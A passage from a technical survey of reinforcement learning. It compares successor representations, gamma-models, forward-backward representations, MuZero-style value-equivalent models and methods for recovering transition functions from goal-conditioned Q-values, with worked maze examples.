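In the six-square maze, suppose the two features record entering B and entering F, where the trip ends. The policy takes a shortest route to F. From A, ψ is (1, 0.81) for "right" and (0, 0.81) for "down". If the reward for entering B becomes −0.5 and the reward for entering F stays at 1, the Q-values are 0.31 for "right" and 0.81 for "down", so the agent switches to the lower route without further training.

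It fails under two other changes. A penalty for entering E isn't a weighted sum of these features, so the agent can at best use the closest approximation. A reward of 1 for each visit to B can be written in terms of the features, but ψ gives "right" in A a value of 1, because the policy passes through B only once. Going back and forth between A and B would be worth about 5.3.

The usual remedy for the second problem is to learn successor features for several policies and, in each state, take the action with the highest Q-value under any of them, a method called generalised policy improvement. With exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the collection, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) recounts. It may still be much worse than the best possible policy. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and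 Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee holds even for rewards outside the span of the features.

### Gamma-models and contrastive learning

Hand-picked features discard information, but a table of states is impossible when the state is something like a list of joint angles. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) proposed the γ-model, a network that takes a state and an action and generates a future state under the policy. The generated state comes from the next step with probability 1 − γ, from the one after with probability γ(1 − γ), and so on. If the agent starts in the kitchen and its first action also comes from the policy, an exact γ-model with γ = 0.5 returns the kitchen with probability 0.846 and the hall with probability 0.154. These are the entries of M without the initial visit. In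 general they must be rescaled to add up to 1, but with γ = 0.5 they already do.

Janner and colleagues train the γ-model on target states from two sources. With probability 1 − γ, the target is the next state the agent observed. Otherwise, it is a sample from the model's own prediction from that next state. When γ = 0, every target is an observed next state, so the γ-model becomes an ordinary one-step model. The method is off-policy, like Q-learning.

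A γ-model can evaluate its policy under any reward that depends on the state. The Q-value is the average reward of the sampled states, divided by 1 − γ. A γ-model also needs fewer steps than a one-step model to predict far ahead. To cover 95% of the future at a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step model needs 299 steps, while a γ-model with γ = 0.9 needs 29 by the formula of Janner and colleagues. But errors build up during training, when the model learns from its own predictions, rather than during use. A γ-model also doesn't find the best policy for a new reward, and once the agent improves its policy, the model still describes the old one.

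Contrastive goal-conditioned learning estimates the same future distribution by classification. The agent trains a classifier to tell apart states that it reached some time after taking action a in s and states drawn at random from all its data. If both kinds are equally common, the ideal classifier's odds for a state g are

(probability of g in the future of s and a) / (overall frequency of g)

If the agent spends two thirds of its time in the kitchen and one third in the hall, the ratio for the hall when starting in the kitchen is 0.154/0.333, or about 0.46. To reach a goal, the agent picks the action with the highest ratio. The goal's overall frequency is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) mentions C-learning as one way to learn successor measures. C-learning trains its classifier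 recursively, as in temporal-difference learning.

Such an agent can aim for any target state that its classifier handles well, but combined goals are harder. If the agent follows a different policy for each target, adding its predictions for B and for D does not give the value of any single policy. Blier and colleagues point out more generally that goal-dependent values contain no information on how to optimise a mixture of goals.

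### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier set out to learn one object that would yield the best policy for any reward function, with no planning. Their forward-backward representation consists of two learned functions that each output d numbers. F(s, a, z) describes the future of a state and action under a policy labelled z, and B(s′, a′) describes how the agent can get to a state and action. The label z is itself a list of d numbers. Training aims at two conditions:

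M_z(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′)

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

M_z is the successor representation of policy π_z over state-action pairs, and ρ is the frequency of each pair in the training data. The agent learns F and B from transitions without any rewards, using temporal-difference updates for many random values of z.

When the agent is given a reward function r, it sets z to the average of r(s, a)B(s, a) over its data. By the first condition, F(s, a, z) · z is the sum of M_z times the reward, which is the Q-value of π_z. By the second condition, π_z always picks the action with the highest Q-value. Any policy that does this with its own Q-values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so π_z is optimal.

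In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, success at reaching arbitrary goals rose with d, and the best versions matched goal-conditioned Q-learning on a simulated robot arm and on Ms. Pac-Man. On Ms. Pac-Man, goal-conditioned Q-learning worked only with hindsight relabelling. The same trained representation also handled tasks that an already trained goal-conditioned agent couldn't, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places, or going to the nearer of two targets.

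The main weakness comes from keeping d small. M is invertible, so it has full rank, and a product of short lists can only approximate it. Touati and Ollivier expect the approximation to keep long-range patterns and blur local detail. In the two-room example, keeping only the most persistent pattern turns both rows of M into (1.33, 0.67), the long-run 2:1 split between the rooms. The two starting points become indistinguishable, and the formula for P no longer applies because the matrix has no inverse. In a four-room maze with d = 25, the trained agent often stopped right next to its goal.

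Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 24 for the six-square maze and infinite for a continuous space. With a smaller d, some rewards make the error in the optimal Q-values arbitrarily large. This is compatible with Touati and Ollivier's guarantee that the loss in performance is proportional to the approximation error, because their bound also grows with the size of the rewards.

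Training is a separate problem because F determines the policies, and the policies determine what F should predict. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence fails because of this circularity, though training might still converge. When they trained the method in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct answers, the error in the ratio M/ρ was still about 0.04 after 100,000 steps. A contrastive classifier estimates the same kind of ratio, and they show that forward-backward training amounts to fitting it by regression.

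Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, drops z from F and learns M only for the policy that generated the data. For a new reward, it then makes a single improvement to that policy. In the three-state environment its errors fell below one in a million, although its target was easier. It averaged higher scores than the original method in eight of ten groups of control tasks, but many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. The largest gain was on a simulated four-legged walker, where the score rose from 246 to 645. On several goal-reaching tasks, methods that learn distances to goals did considerably better than either. The one-step method also gives up the original promise, because some rewards require behaviour that a single improvement won't reach.

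### Temporal difference models

Forward-backward learning deals with policy dependence by covering many policies. The temporal difference models of Pong and colleagues offer a way to remove it, by shortening the prediction until no later action is left. Each value has a goal g and a number of remaining steps τ as inputs:

Q(s, a, g, 0) = −E[ D(s′, g) ]

Q(s, a, g, τ) = E[ max Q(s′, a′, g, τ − 1) ] for τ > 0

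D is a distance between states, and E is the average over next states. The value indicates how close the agent will be to g when time runs out, if it tries to reach g. The agent learns this value by Q-learning, and relabelling lets each observed transition be used to train the value for every goal and every horizon.

In the maze, let D be the number of squares across plus the number down between two squares, ignoring walls. "Right" in B leads to C, so at horizon zero its value is 0 for the goal C and −1 for F. At horizon one, its value for F is 0, because the agent can step down from C. The horizon-one value therefore assumes a good second action, while the horizon-zero value depends only on s′. When transitions are deterministic, the next state is the goal whose horizon-zero value is 0, so a complete set of these values amounts to a one-step model.

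Randomness complicates this. Suppose "right" in B succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in B. The values are then −0.2 for C and −0.8 for B. These values still reflect the probabilities, but no goal has the value 0, so a planner that looks for a zero will not find one.

Pong and colleagues use these values in planning. At horizon zero, a planner can search for the sequence of states and actions with the highest total reward, subject to each step having the value 0. This works for any reward function. With longer horizons, the planner can skip the states in between, but then it can count only the rewards at the states where it stops. In one version, the network outputs a predicted state f(s, a, g, τ), and the Q-value is minus the distance from f to g. Q-learning thus trains something very like a next-state predictor, but the training objective constrains only this distance,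 so f is certain to equal the next state only when g is the next state.

Pong and colleagues report that the method learned roughly as efficiently as model-based methods on simulated control tasks and ended with better performance. But a poorly chosen distance measure can mislead the agent. If it is at B and has one step to get as close as possible to E, its best option is to stay against the wall, where it is one square from E but needs three steps to get there.

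### Continuum or boundary

The table orders these objects roughly by how much of the dynamics an exact version determines and how far it depends on a policy.

| Learned object | Policy assumed after the first action | What an exact version determines |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values for one reward | one | usually not the effect of each action |
| Successor features | one | the future of the chosen features |
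| Successor representation over states | one | transitions averaged over the policy |
| γ-model, or successor representation with the first action as input | one | each action's transitions, given the policy |
| Forward-backward representation | one for each z | each action's transitions, if d is large enough |
| Temporal difference model at horizon zero | none | each action's transitions, if deterministic |
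| Transition function | none | each action's transitions |

General value functions can fall anywhere in this order, depending on the questions.

Several of the researchers behind these methods see a continuum. Blier and colleagues place successor states "in between model-free and model-based", and Janner and colleagues call the γ-model a hybrid. The mathematics is consistent with this view, since a long-range prediction gradually becomes a one-step model as γ or τ changes. Blier and colleagues also found that two ways of learning M make the same changes to it in a finite environment, given the right learning rate. The first counts transitions, estimates P and inverts I − γP after each observation. The second corrects M directly, without storing an estimate of P, using a rule they call the Bellman–Newton update.

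The case for a boundary is that a transition function remains correct when the agent changes its behaviour. Lehnert and Littman draw the line on this basis, with model-free learning making predictions for one particular strategy and model-based learning making them for any strategy. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, similarly distinguish a model, which can be used to answer virtually any question about the future given enough computing time, from stored predictions that can be used to answer only some.

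Suppose that in the two-room example the actions work and the agent decides to leave the kitchen half the time instead of 10%. The environment hasn't changed, so a model of "stay" and "move" needs no correction. But M becomes about [[1.412, 0.588], [0.235, 1.765]]. Even the row for the hall changes, although the agent behaves there exactly as before. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people have similar difficulty adjusting to such changes.

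Researchers draw a related distinction in zero-shot reinforcement learning, which aims to handle new rewards without further training. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) include forward-backward learning and generalised policy improvement in the field but exclude planning, because planning creates behaviour that the learned representation did not already encode. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy in practice, since searching a large collection of stored policies can also take a lot of computation.

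Predictions that depend on one policy can still determine what every action does. This is true of the matrices M and M_a, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves it for Q-values for a rich enough set of rewards. To evaluate an entirely different policy, however, an agent with M and M_a must either learn again or first work out P_a and so use a transition function. Policy dependence matters more over longer horizons, because any prediction beyond the next state must either take the later actions as inputs or assume a policy. In a γ-model, the next state accounts for a share 1 − γ of the predicted future, so the policy affects half of the prediction when γ = 0.5 and all but 1% when γ = 0.99.

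## Models that predict value but not the world

Successor representations and their relatives start from values and add information about the dynamics. By contrast, some model-based methods plan with an explicit model but train it to produce correct values, whether or not its transitions are correct.

### Value equivalence

Suppose a planner's model of the six-square maze is correct except that "right" in B leads through the wall to E instead of to C. When the goal is F, C and E have the same value at every stage of the planner's calculation, so the planner computes the same numbers and prefers the same actions as it would with the true model.

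The agent has to check its position after each step. The false model predicts that going right three times leads from A through B and E to F, but in the real maze the third move runs into the outer wall at C. An agent that plans again at C goes down and reaches F.

If the goal changes to D and F becomes an ordinary square, the error does affect the values. The true value of "right" in B is 0.729, since C is three steps from D. Under the false model its value is 0.9, the same as that of "left", so the agent may go back and forth between B and C.

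Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v for a policy π is:

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The true and false models of the maze are value equivalent for all policies and for all functions that assign the same number to C and E.

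The practical argument for value equivalence is that a model with limited capacity shouldn't use that capacity on details that don't affect planning. Grimm and colleagues tested this by restricting the rank of the model's transition matrices in two small environments. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models fitted to the observed transitions, especially under the tightest restrictions.

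### How MuZero learns and searches

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It has three learned functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as Go positions, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
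- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play. It encodes the starting position of each stretch and runs the dynamics function five steps forward with the recorded actions. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, and the predicted policy with the moves that its search recommended. It compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and in Atari with the rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce these errors. Nothing in the loss compares a hidden state with a later observation. As Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, this leaves the agent free to learn whatever internal rules help it plan best.

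These targets still rule out some false models. In the maze, the best action is "down" in C and "right" in E, so a MuZero model that moved from B to E instead of C would predict the right value but the wrong policy. But if the maze also had a lamp that flickered without affecting the reward, the hidden state could omit it.

To choose a move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current hidden state. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

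Q(s, a) + c · prior(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after taking a in s, and prior(s, a) is the prediction function's probability for a. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried a in s, N(s) is the total for all actions in s, and c varies only slowly. The second term favours actions that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the explored tree, the dynamics function adds one hidden state, the prediction function evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero favours the action it has tried most often.

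MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set records for average performance on 57 Atari games. In Go, its search performed as well as one that used the true rules, even with a hundred times more search time per move than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations, and the policy played well without any search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This comparison changes both the objective and the search, so it doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

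MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, even if the environment is random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that a single state can be enough for correct value predictions one step ahead. But if a model samples its next state, this type of value-prediction loss can favour a false model. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A correct model samples the wrong state half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A false model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions from the loss removes this bias.

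### Tests of what the model learned

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proved that minimising a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits the model's value error for the policy that collects the data, if errors in the value function are fairly evenly spread. The proof gives no guarantee for other policies, although planning is meant to find a better one.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For MuZero's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, even within the length used in training. The paper also checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The model's errors were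 larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues also tested the search with random play inside the model in place of the value estimates, and with the same prior for every action. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true dynamics. When they restored the learned prior, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior helps partly because it steers the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving MuZero a more powerful representation of values and policies. MuZero usually uses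 its value estimates to cut the search short, so this test is harder than normal play, and the failures don't show that the model is useless in an ordinary search.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder alongside MuZero to turn hidden states back into boards or screens. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball were often blurred or missing. The search can still work despite some of these errors, and in Go the errors in the values partly cancelled out when averaged. More simulations improved play in both board games, but several thousand reduced the scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Since the decoder also shaped the hidden states during training, an ordinary MuZero's hidden states may contain less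 information about the board than these images suggest.

Other systems also perform well with inaccurate models. TD-MPC2, a model-based algorithm for continuous control, trains its dynamics together with predictions of reward and value. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) removed the reward, value and policy components and planned with the learned dynamics alone. Performance held up where the dynamics were accurate, but fell sharply for agents that had learned Pendulum and CartPole from images, whose predicted hidden states bore almost no relation to the actual ones. The removed components had been compensating for the poor dynamics. The paper measured accuracy on data from a random policy, so unfamiliar behaviour may explain part of the error, as it does in MuZero.

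### Model-free agents that learn from predictions

If a model's main benefit is a better representation, an agent might get that benefit without planning. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested this with the MR.Q algorithm in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An encoder turns each state, and each state-action pair, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A linear predictor uses the pair's embedding to estimate the reward, the next state's embedding and whether the episode ends. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors in these predictions over a few steps at a time. The value function and the policy take the embeddings as inputs but learn by ordinary model-free updates from real experience.

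Using the same settings in all 118 environments, MR.Q had the best average results on two sets of control tasks. It came slightly behind a specialised model-free method on a third set, and behind the model-based DreamerV3 on Atari, although DreamerV3 used 40 times as many parameters. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained the encoder through the value function alone, the average score fell on all four benchmarks. On Atari, it fell by 0.78 on a scale where human performance is 1. The predictions therefore help even though the agent never plans with them. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show planning is unnecessary in harder tasks.

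They call MR.Q model-free, while noting that it blurs the boundary. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also classes it as model-free, on the grounds that it neither plans nor learns from imagined trajectories. The usual classification depends on what the algorithm does with its predictions:

| Algorithm | Loss or update compares predicted and actual next states | Plans or learns from imagined steps | Usual class |
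|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no | model-free |
| MR.Q | yes, as embeddings | no | model-free |
| MuZero | no | yes | model-based |
| Dyna-Q | yes | yes | model-based |

MR.Q's predictor improves the agent's actions indirectly, by improving the embeddings during training. Deleting it after training would leave MR.Q's behaviour unchanged, whereas MuZero cannot search without its dynamics function. Yet MR.Q's training objective is closer to learning a transition function than MuZero's is, so an algorithm's class is a poor guide to how much its networks represent about the environment.

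The training losses also fit on a single scale. Voelcker and colleagues analyse a family of losses in which the agent runs its model for m steps and then compares the predicted value with a target from real experience. Setting m to 1 or more gives losses like MuZero's, while m = 0 gives ordinary temporal-difference learning.

### When only the true model remains

A planner with one goal can ignore a great deal, but each additional function that it must update correctly may rule out more false models. In the maze, any function that gives C and E different numbers rules out the false entry for "right" in B. Grimm and colleagues prove that, with enough policies and functions, only the true model remains. For S states, A actions, m policies and k functions, the value-equivalent transition functions have at most this many degrees of freedom:

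S · (S · A − m · k)

In the maze, four policies and three functions leave at most 6 × (24 − 12) = 72. Four policies and six functions leave none. The result holds under several conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the rewards are known.
- The functions are linearly independent. The update is linear in the next state's value, so a weighted sum of functions already matched adds no information.
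- The policies cover every action in every state. "Always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right" are enough. If no policy ever goes left, no number of functions can determine where "left" leads.
- The set of candidate models includes the true one. Otherwise there may be no value-equivalent model at all.
- Every policy's update is exactly right for every function.

Many goals can together provide enough value functions to determine the transition function. In the maze, the optimal value functions for the six possible goals are linearly independent, so a model that updates all of them correctly for every action must have the true transition function.

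The last condition is stricter than proper value equivalence, the subject of the 2021 paper. Proper value equivalence only requires the model to give each policy its correct values under one reward function. Each policy's update must be right for that policy's own value function, but not for those of other policies. Grimm and colleagues show that many false models can meet this requirement even when it covers every possible policy. In a maze of four rooms, they found a model that allows diagonal moves, which are impossible in the real maze, and still gives every policy its correct values. Planning with any model that gives every policy its correct values leads to an optimal policy for that reward function.

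The model loses this freedom when it must also give correct values for enough other rewards. In a finite environment, a policy's values under a full set of independent state rewards determine its successor representation, and hence its average transitions. The values of the four "always" policies under these rewards therefore determine the effect of every action. MuZero trains on one reward, with data from its own recent policies, which falls far short of these conditions. An agent trained on many goals may come much closer. Letcher and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the Q-values of agents that have no explicit model.

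## Recovering the environment from goal-conditioned values

Suppose an action ends the episode in one of three states, X, Y or Z, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards for arriving there are 1, 0 and 2, so the action's Q-value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. An observer who knows the rewards and the Q-value cannot recover the probabilities, because probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 would give the same Q-value. But if the agent has learned values for three separate goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for arriving in one of the states and 0 for the others, the action's Q-values for these goals are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the probabilities.

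Letcher and colleagues extend this idea from one action to whole environments. They ask when an observer can work out the transition function from the Q-values of an agent that learned without a model, and give a method for doing so. The observer knows the agent's Q-values and policy for each goal, the rewards that define each goal, and the discount factor, but has no access to the environment.

### The linear system

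Most actions don't end the episode, so their Q-values mix the probabilities of the next states with the rewards that come later. The observer can separate the two because the agent's own Q-values include an estimate of what each next state is worth. For a next state s′ and a goal g, let

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g)

Here r(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ when the goal is g. V(s′, g) is the average of the agent's Q-values in s′, weighted by how often its policy for g chooses each action. M(s′, g) is therefore the total worth of landing in s′, and the Bellman equation becomes

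Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

The observer knows everything in this equation except P. For a given state and action, each goal gives one linear equation in the same unknown probabilities. Together these equations form the system MP = Q, where M is a table with one row for each goal and one column for each state, P lists the probabilities of the next states, and Q lists the action's Q-values for all the goals. M is the same for every state and action.

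If the rank of M, which is the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states, every change in the probabilities alters at least one Q-value, so only one P fits. If the rank is lower, several world models may be value equivalent. In the opening example, the rewards 1, 0 and 2 give a table with one row, so its rank is 1, but there are three unknowns. Going from the true probabilities to the false ones adds 0.2 to the probability of X and takes 0.1 from those of Y and Z, which changes the Q-value by 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.

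### P-learning

In a small environment, the observer can solve the system directly. For larger ones, Letcher and colleagues propose P-learning, which reverses the roles in Q-learning. A Q-learner adjusts its values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a guess about the environment until it fits them. With a table of probabilities, it works as follows:

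1. Start with a guess P for the probabilities that follow each state and action.
2. Calculate the Q-values that this guess implies, MP.
3. Subtract the agent's actual Q-values to find the error for each goal.
4. Adjust each probability according to how much it contributes to these errors, and return to step 2.

The adjustment in step 4 is

new P = old P − α Mᵀ(M · old P − Q)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged and α is the step size. In the example with three goals, M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the first guess is 1/3 for each state and α = 0.5, one update gives about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. Each further update halves the remaining distance to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

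Letcher and colleagues prove that the updates converge if α lies between 0 and 2/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of M, the greatest factor by which M can stretch a list of numbers. Starting from a guess P₀, the limit is

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which is the ordinary inverse if M has one. The first term is the part of the answer that the Q-values determine. The second is the part left over from the initial guess, where the Q-values provide no information. If the rank of M equals the number of states, the second term is zero, and if the Q-values are also exact, the limit is the true transition function.

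With the single reward function of 1, 0 and 2, P-learning that starts from equal probabilities converges to about 0.29, 0.33 and 0.25. These numbers give a Q-value of 0.8, but the 0.33 for Y is still the initial guess, and the three sum to 0.88 rather than 1. A variant of P-learning projects every guess back onto valid probabilities, which corrects the total but cannot supply the missing information.

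For large or continuous environments, a neural network replaces the table. The procedure repeatedly picks a goal, a state and an action, samples next states from the network, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch in the Bellman equation. An unbiased update needs two independent samples of the next state. These are awkward to get in ordinary temporal-difference learning, where the environment would have to supply two outcomes from the same state, but here the network generates both. If the environment is deterministic, the network can output a single next state instead. The targets stay fixed throughout, unlike in Q-learning, so P-learning is a standard supervised learning problem.

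### How many goals are enough

In a finite deterministic environment, one goal is usually enough to recover the environment. An action leads to a single state, so its Q-values must equal that state's column in M, and the observer can identify the state by finding the matching column. This works if no two columns are the same. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the columns all differ for almost every reward function (the exceptions have zero volume in the space of reward functions).

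The exceptions include some very common rewards. In the six-square maze, if only reaching F is rewarded, C and E have the same entry, 0.9. An extra reward of 0.01 for entering C removes the ambiguity. The entries for A to F are then about 0.74, 0.82, 0.91, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, and the Q-value of "right" in B is 0.91, which matches only C. More generally, Letcher and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the rewards. They also prove that a reward shaped like a bell curve around a target works for almost every target position.

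Their error bound for this case depends on the distance Δ between the two most similar columns. Let ε be the largest total error, summed over goals, in the Q-values of any action. Their proof shows that column matching recovers every transition exactly if

ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm))

where m is the number of actions. (The theorem itself multiplies by 1 + γm where the proof divides, which appears to be a misprint.) If the agent has the same policy for all goals, as it must when there is only one, m drops out of the formula. In the modified maze, the closest columns are those of B and D, which differ by 0.009, so the bound requires Q-values accurate to about 0.002. Once ε reaches Δ/2, no method can succeed in the worst case. A single goal may therefore be enough in theory but demand more accurate values than an agent is likely to learn.

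Recovering a stochastic environment with n states generally takes n goals, because M must have rank n. Almost any set of n reward functions gives M this rank. The usual choice of one target state per goal also works, for all but a finite number of discount factors. Letcher and colleagues construct an exception with three states in which the agent, for two of its goals, never leaves one of the non-target states. In this example, M falls short of full rank only when γ is exactly 1/√2, or about 0.707. If the agent follows the same policy for every goal, M is essentially its successor representation and always has full rank.

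For stochastic environments, the errors in an action's recovered probabilities add up to at most

‖M⁺‖ (1 + γm) ε

provided that the M calculated from the agent's approximate values has full rank. The factor ‖M⁺‖ measures how much solving the system can amplify errors, and it is large when some goals provide almost the same information as others. With one target per state and a single policy, the bound simplifies to 4ε/(1 − 2ε) for ε below 0.5. A Q-value error of 0.05 then allows a total error of about 0.22 in the probabilities. No method can guarantee a worst-case error below (1 + γ)ε/2, so in this case the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible.

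Many environments lie between these cases because each action can lead to only a few states. If there are at most N possible next states and the observer knows which they are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards. In the opening example, the goals for X and Y give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, so the probability of Z must be 0.1. If the observer doesn't know which states are possible, two candidate answers can differ in the probabilities of up to 2N states, so 2N − 1 goals are needed.

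Continuous environments have infinitely many states, so the results depend more on where the goals lie than on how many there are. The table summarises the main conditions, all of which assume exact Q-values.

| Environment | Sufficient goals | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | 1 | almost every reward function |
| Finite, at most N next states per action | N − 1 if the observer knows which, otherwise 2N − 1 | almost every set of reward functions |
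| Finite, stochastic | n, the number of states | almost every set of reward functions |
| Continuous, deterministic | target regions covering the state space and a margin around it | the episode ends on arrival |
| Continuous, deterministic, d dimensions | 2d + 1 bell-curve goals | one policy for all goals, and very smooth values |
| Continuous, stochastic | bell-curve goals filling a small region, or target regions covering the state space and a margin | one policy for all goals |

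In a deterministic environment, the values for target-region goals let the observer tell which state an action leads to. For any two states x and y, some target region contains x but not y. Landing in x gives a reward of 1 immediately, while landing in y is worth at most γ because the agent needs at least one more step to reach the region. The two states therefore have different values for that goal. A finite number of bell-curve goals can also be enough when episodes end near the target, but in the construction by Letcher and colleagues the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Their error bounds cover only finite environments.

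### Varying the policy or the discount factor

An agent could also learn many value functions for a single reward, by varying the discount factor or the policy it evaluates. The demons in Horde can do both. Letcher and colleagues prove that this doesn't generally substitute for training on a variety of goals.

A small change to the opening example shows why. Suppose X, Y and Z trap the agent instead of ending the episode, and give it rewards of 1, 0 and 2 respectively at every step forever. Their values are then 1/(1 − γ), 0 and 2/(1 − γ). Changing the discount factor rescales all three values equally, and changing the policy has no effect once the agent is trapped. The action's Q-value is 0.8/(1 − γ) under both the true and the false probabilities, so no combination of policies and discount factors can distinguish the two. Letcher and colleagues construct such environments for every number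 of states from four upwards, and show that no single reward function is enough in them.

In other environments, extra policies do help. If the only reward in the maze is for reaching F, a policy that always goes down has a value of 1 in C and 0 in E, where the agent pushes against the outer wall forever. Under this policy, the Q-value of "right" in B is 0.9, which is possible only if the action leads to C.

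### Earlier results

Several researchers had already used the Bellman equation to recover dynamics. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem that optimal value functions encode deterministic environments. According to an earlier draft by Letcher and colleagues, the theorem uses a separate target-state reward for each state, so it covers many goals. It recovers the environment only up to relabelling and fails for stochastic dynamics. The draft attributes this failure to the use of state values, which, unlike Q-values, don't give separate information about each action.

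Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022), in *World Value Functions*, trained an agent with every state as a goal, then solved the Bellman equations, one per goal, for the transition probabilities. This is essentially the system MP = Q, although they did not establish when its solution is unique. In a grid of four rooms, some of the inferred transitions were wrong because the agent's values were not close to optimal for every state and goal. They fixed this by considering only neighbouring squares as possible next states.

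Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, used a single value function in a deterministic environment. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the value of the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

The observer then looks for the state with this value. In a finite environment, the method requires every state to have a different value. In a five-by-five grid with random rewards, it recovered every transition when the values were precise enough. For continuous environments, Adamczyk assumes that the difference in value between any two states is greater than L times the distance between them. The error in the predicted next state is then less than (1 + γ)ε/(γL), where ε is the largest error in any Q-value.

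Adamczyk left open which rewards give all states different values. Letcher and colleagues largely answered this for finite environments with their single-goal theorem, since almost all rewards do. Assuming that all states have different values is much more restrictive in continuous environments, because a continuous value function cannot satisfy this if the state has two or more dimensions, such as position and velocity. Adamczyk suggested using several value functions to narrow down the candidates, which is how extra goals help in a deterministic environment.

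### FourRooms

Letcher and colleagues tested their method on agents trained with PQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, together with hindsight relabelling. They trained ten agents for each setting. They then extracted a world model, calculated the best policy within it for goals the agent had not trained on, and ran that policy in the real environment.

Their finite environment, FourRooms, is a grid of 68 squares with four actions. They used three versions:

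- In the deterministic version, actions always work. One goal was enough to recover every transition, and the resulting policies were optimal on both unseen goals.
- In the windy version, the agent moves as intended half the time and at a right angle to the intended direction otherwise. With four goals, the policies came within about 1% of the optimal return.
- In the teleporting version, four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room. With 20 goals, the policies came within about 0.1% of the optimal return, although the general theorem requires 68 goals.

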